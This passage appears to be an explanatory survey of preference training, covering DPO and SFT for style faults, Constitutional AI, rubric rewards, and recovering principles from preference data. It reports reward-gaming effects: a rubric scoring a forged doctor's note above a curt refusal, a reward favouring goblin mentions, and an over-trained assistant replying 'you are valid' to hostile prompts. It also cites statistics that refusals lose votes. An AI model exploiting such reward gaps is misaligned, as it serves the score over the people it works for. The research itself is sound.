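Boggia tried to remove the "not X, but Y" construction from Italian text by training small adapters. He first ran DPO on 570 pairs, each with a plain version chosen over an emphatic one. The adapter learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but on new prompts the construction became slightly more common, rising from 60.3 to 68.9 uses per 10,000 words. He then ran SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 797 plain versions alone, and the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7.

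SFT pushes much harder against frequent faults than against rare ones, so it may have worked because the habit was so common. DPO's failure is less informative because the SFT run had more data and a larger adapter, and the two runs started from different rates of the habit.

The SFT model used the figure 1.7 times per 10,000 words, far less than people do (about 12 in Italian arguments and 14 in speeches, from a narrow sample of authors). Boggia partly corrected this by applying the adapter at reduced strength. At three-quarters strength, the rate in arguments was 12.3, close to the human rate, but speeches had none. He also tried three methods that need no training. A one-line instruction to avoid the figure cut its use by about 70% in Claude's speeches and arguments. In a separate test, picking whichever of six drafts used the figure least lowered the overall rate from 59.9 to 20.9, and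 a second pass that rewrote each draft plainly lowered it to zero.

These small pilots measured only how often the figure appeared. Boggia recommends checking that the text keeps its meaning and that the remaining corrections suit their context, but he hasn't reported such checks. He also proposes adding pairs in which the plain version is preferred to the emphatic one to a model's main preference training, or adjusting the model's internal activations as it writes, but he didn't test either.

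### What replaces a banned phrase

When a model stops using a phrase, the probability of that phrase shifts to the alternatives. If software blocks Elara in the earlier example, Nadia's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, making Nadia the most likely name. The Antislop pipeline's configuration file calls for at least two rounds, because new overused phrases can appear once the first set has gone.

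Training can spread the lost probability more evenly. FTPO raises several alternatives at once, whereas DPO raises one per example. This may partly explain why vocabulary shrank by 26% after DPO with 8,000 phrases and by only 5% after FTPO. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, a related approach for whole answers, which keeps good but unusual ones when selecting preference data.

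In extreme cases, preference training can concentrate much of the probability on a single token. *ECHO* (2026) reports that in some runs, the share of positions in the rejected answers where one particular token was the most likely rose from under 10% to over half within 100 to 300 steps. In Llama models trained on UltraFeedback, that token was a blank space.

Labellers can also dislike one overused word but not others. The participants in India marked down abstracts that opened with "delve" but showed no such dislike of the other overused words. Labels from people like them would make "delve" rarer but could leave "underscore" and "intricate" as common as before. A developer who counts only the banned words would miss this, so the model's whole vocabulary is worth comparing with human writing again after each round of training.

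## Preferences made from written descriptions, and descriptions recovered from preferences

Anthropic trained Claude 3's character by having the model rank its own answers against a written list of traits. This seems to conflict with the idea that comparisons suit behaviours people can recognise but not describe, because someone had to describe the traits before the model could rank answers by them. The developer could put that description in the prompt, or have a model write demonstrations from it, so the rankings would appear to add nothing.

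### Sixteen principles in place of labellers

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote short lists of principles, by their own account in an ad hoc way, and trained in two stages:

1. A model that had learned to be helpful but not harmless answers a harmful request, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It criticises its answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites it. After several rounds of this, SFT trains a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
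2. The new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and another model picks the better one according to a random choice from 16 principles. The rest is ordinary RLHF, with these choices in place of human labels for harm.

Under one principle, the judge picked the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, and people supplied 135,296 about helpfulness. The reward model learned to predict the judge's probability that an answer was better, such as 0.7, which worked much better than training on labels of 0 or 1.

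Crowdworkers found the final assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". But when Anthropic collected those labels, it had simply asked for the more harmless answer, which rewarded evasion. In the final test, crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained why the assistant objected. Some of the final assistant's advantage therefore comes from the change in instructions.

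AI feedback has since become common. Lambert writes that many people who take up RLHF for new teams or projects skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models, although nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models. In *Lecture 7*, he gives cost and speed as reasons and adds that training on model-generated data only worked once models as good as GPT-4 arrived. Anthropic's 2022 results suggest that less capable models were good enough to spot harm. A chapter summary from Manning, his publisher, describes mixed systems that send hard or sensitive cases to people and use AI for high-volume work.

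### What the rankings might add

One reply to the objection is that somebody still has to apply a description to each case. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 runs a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe, but later let them out because confinement might do more harm. Both decisions follow from the rule against letting people come to harm.

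Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the choice between answers can vary under the same list of principles. They compared giving a model the whole list with taking a separate vote for each principle, and the two methods picked the same answer 73% of the time. Different models also agreed on which answer a principle favoured 73% of the time, but agreement within a single model was only 81%, so much of the disagreement would occur even without a change of model.

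This is good evidence that a description alone doesn't settle what the model should do. It also shows that "describable" here means the description names a behaviour the judge can already recognise, as "backflip" does. Someone who had never met a polite person couldn't apply the principle about politeness, but a language model can, because its training text describes many polite people. This explains why developers need a judge, but it doesn't explain why they need comparisons, because a model can also use its judgement to rewrite answers for SFT.

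The judgements also come from a model, and the developer may disagree with them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) therefore proposes adding human decisions about varied cases to the principles, much as courts rely on earlier rulings. He et al. tried rewriting ambiguous rules and telling judges how to interpret them. Both methods made the judgements more consistent on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations.

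Another reply is that after training, the developer no longer has to put the description in every prompt. Open Character Training supports this, since its trained characters generally lasted better than prompted ones. But demonstrations can also remove the need for a prompt, as in context distillation, where a model learns to answer without a prompt as it would have answered with it. Bai and colleagues had used context distillation in earlier work and dropped it because reinforcement learning improved the model much more, though they give no figures for the comparison.

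The remaining reply is that the contrast with a rejected answer teaches something the description leaves out. Bai and colleagues' assistant became less harmful in the second stage, when it learned from comparisons. However, that stage started from the first stage's model and used hundreds of thousands of extra prompts, so more SFT might have helped too. The experiment with bold headings gives cleaner evidence that a pair can teach something neither answer shows on its own.

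The contrast can also add something unwanted, as when OpenAI's reward for a playful style favoured mentions of goblins. When Anthropic's assistant was trained for too long, it told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most hostile prompts. The rankings had exposed a gap in the written principles, so Bai and colleagues rewrote some of them to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

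### Scoring an answer against a checklist

A rubric is a more detailed description that lists criteria for one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about medicine and science. A stronger model read each question with a reference answer and wrote separate criteria, about 7.5 per question on average.

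One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give over the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The full correction is 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150. The rubric labels the formula and the safe dose as essential, the reason for a partial correction as important, and a comment on how severe the case is as optional. It lists failing to mention the danger of correcting too fast as a pitfall.

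For each criterion $j$, a judge decides whether the answer meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$). With weights $w_j$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An answer earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the mistake, so an item worded as "does not mention the risks" would reward the omission if it had a positive weight. In a second version, which did best overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10, with no fixed weights.

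The table shows scores on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that judges mark against rubrics written by physicians. All the models except the first were trained with reinforcement learning, and those trained with rubrics used the single-score version.

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10, judge sees only the answer and prompt | 23.9% |
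| Score from 1 to 10, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric people wrote | 34.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method scored 32.0%, close to a tie with the 31.7% for scoring with a reference answer, although they state that it was significantly better. Showing the judge a good answer raised the score by about 8 points without any rubric, and turning that answer into criteria added another 4. The test also uses rubrics for marking, which gives rubric methods an advantage. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over plain scoring was at most 7%.

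None of these models learned from preference pairs, so the results don't show whether rubrics work better than pairs for training. The closest evidence comes from a test of the judges, in which Gunjal and colleagues paired answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions. Judges of every size were more likely to score the approved answer above the altered one when they had the rubric, and small judges improved most.

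A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked less well than a separate rubric for each prompt, which supports the view that descriptions need to be worked out case by case. How the criteria were weighted mattered less. In a separate test, removing the importance labels changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

Rubrics can also work alongside the program checks that developers use for word counts and other formats. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites research in which using program checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

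### A considerate refusal

Suppose a user writes that their father died on Tuesday, their manager won't give them time off, and they want a fake doctor's note. A developer wants the model to refuse considerately and writes five criteria, using the weights above. Here are four possible replies:

- **Form letter:** "I'm sorry for your loss. I can't write a doctor's note because it would be a forgery. I can help you ask for bereavement leave instead. Would you like me to do that?"
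- **Ready message:** "I'm so sorry about your dad. I can't fake a doctor's note, and you shouldn't need one. You could send your manager this tonight: 'My father died on Tuesday. I need the rest of the week off and will be back on Monday.' If she still refuses, HR may be able to overrule her."
- **Curt refusal:** "No, I can't write that."
- **Forged note:** Condolences, the fake note and some advice on bereavement leave, in about 100 words.

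| Criterion | Weight | Form letter | Ready message | Curt refusal | Forged note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to write the note | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expresses sympathy | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Offers an honest way to get time off | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has fewer than 50 words | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids a lecture | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

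The forged note scores higher than the curt refusal because its sympathy and advice make up for breaking the essential rule. A developer can fix this by rewarding only replies that decline.

The ranking of the two good replies is harder to fix. I think most people would prefer the reply with a ready-to-send message, which saves a grieving person a task, but the form letter gets full marks. The developer could drop the word limit and add a criterion for drafting the message. That would help here, but another user may want to talk about their father before dealing with their manager, and a draft would seem brisk to them. Training would also reward "I'm sorry for your loss" even if it became mechanical.

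A judge that reads the whole rubric and gives a single score might rank the ready message first and the forged note last, but it would then be using its own idea of consideration, which the five criteria don't cover. A person comparing the two good replies could also choose the ready message without explaining why. With enough such choices, a researcher can try to work out the reasons.

### Turning choices back into principles

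Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with preference pairs and look for a short list of principles that would lead a model to make the same choices:

1. A language model reads each pair and its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
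3. The model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant.
4. The program discards principles that rarely apply or don't help, and keeps those with the most correct votes after subtracting the wrong ones.

Findeis and colleagues test the list of principles by having a model use it to label new pairs. High agreement with the human labels can be misleading, because GPT-4o already agrees with most human choices in AlpacaEval without any list. They therefore also ran the test with all the labels reversed. With principles recovered from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels on 65 new pairs, compared with 27% without the principles. With 324 pairs for recovering the principles and 324 for testing them, the figures were 61% and 34%.

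The principles carried information that GPT-4o wouldn't have supplied itself. But reversing GPT-4o's usual verdicts would have matched about 73% of labels in the smaller test, so the list lost some of their information. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same lists, which suggests that only a capable model may be able to use a description like this. Clifford and colleagues found that such lists recovered an average of 64.5% of ordinary labels across three datasets and six combinations of models.

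Some recovered principles are ones no developer would write down. The answer that better fitted the description "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" won 57% of the time in votes from Arena and 58% in PRISM, a set of conversations with people from many countries. Answers that put neutrality ahead of information won 58% of the time in PRISM but only 41% in Arena.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for differences between the two answers in each pair before considering which one won. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from about four of 32 features. A language model then names each feature from examples, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of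 winning, after allowing for length.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted which answer won with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC is the chance that a predictor scores a random case where the first answer won higher than a random case where it lost, so guessing gives 0.5. A reward model trained on the same data reached 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of its improvement over guessing.

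| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit votes | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

The sustainability result seems to reflect a dislike of irrelevant remarks about the environment rather than opposition to sustainability. The answers tended to bring up the environment when it had nothing to do with the question, and three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even a relevant one. The HH-RLHF result fits Diogo Almeida's argument that reward models learn to penalise expressions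 of doubt.

Many of the refusals in Arena were proper responses to toxic requests, but voters chose the unsafe answer. Reversing the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%) without measurably lowering its other scores. Even an incomplete description recovered from preferences can therefore help a developer correct those preferences.

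Movva and colleagues found that most preferences were specific to a dataset. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports a small set of preferences that holds across topics. These findings are compatible because people can have the same few preferences on every topic and still answer differently on a different website.

### Tacit knowledge or noise?

Lists of principles fail to recover about a third of the labels. Those labels may reflect tacit knowledge, which people use consistently but can't put into words, such as whatever makes the ready message better than the form letter. Or they may be noise from close calls and tired or careless labellers.

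Human agreement gives a rough idea of how much noise to expect. In the earlier summary experiment, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If they were equally likely to make mistakes on every pair, each would depart from a shared verdict about 16% of the time, and a perfect description would match 84% of their labels. If they agreed completely on clear pairs and chose at random on the rest, it would match only 73%. A list that recovers 65% would therefore fall short by 8 to 19 points that noise doesn't explain. This is only a guide, because the datasets are different.

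In Movva and colleagues' results, the reward model predicts choices that the 32 features don't, which also suggests that the features miss something systematic. The features captured 84% of what the embeddings could predict, which puts the embeddings' AUC at about 0.70. Most of the gap between the features and the reward model's AUC of 0.766 therefore arose before anyone tried to name a feature. The English descriptions may lose more information, since the regression used the features' numerical values instead.

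A more direct test would be to show new labellers the pairs where a list of principles does not match the original labels. If the list matches 65% of the labels, for example, the new labellers would see the other 35% of pairs.

| What explains the other 35% | How often new labellers would repeat the original choice on those pairs |
|---|---|
| The list is always right, and labellers slip 35% of the time | 35% |
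| The list is right on 30% of pairs, and labellers toss coins on the rest | 50% |
| Labellers never slip, and the list is wrong on 35% of pairs | 100% |

A rate well above 50% would show that people share a preference missing from the list. AlpacaEval has labels from four people for each of its 648 pairs, so researchers could run a version of this test without collecting new data.

Personal taste would complicate the result, because pooling everyone's labels makes a consistent minority look like noise. In Community Alignment, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Asking the original labellers to judge the same pairs again would show whether their disagreements came from taste or carelessness.

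If a shared preference turned up, it might be one that nobody had described yet. Researchers could ask the labellers for their reasons, add those to the list and see whether the longer list recovered more labels. Clifford and colleagues tried something similar by having a model rewrite weak principles after seeing where they had failed. Accuracy rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%, which is within the margin of error. People might do better than a model. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.
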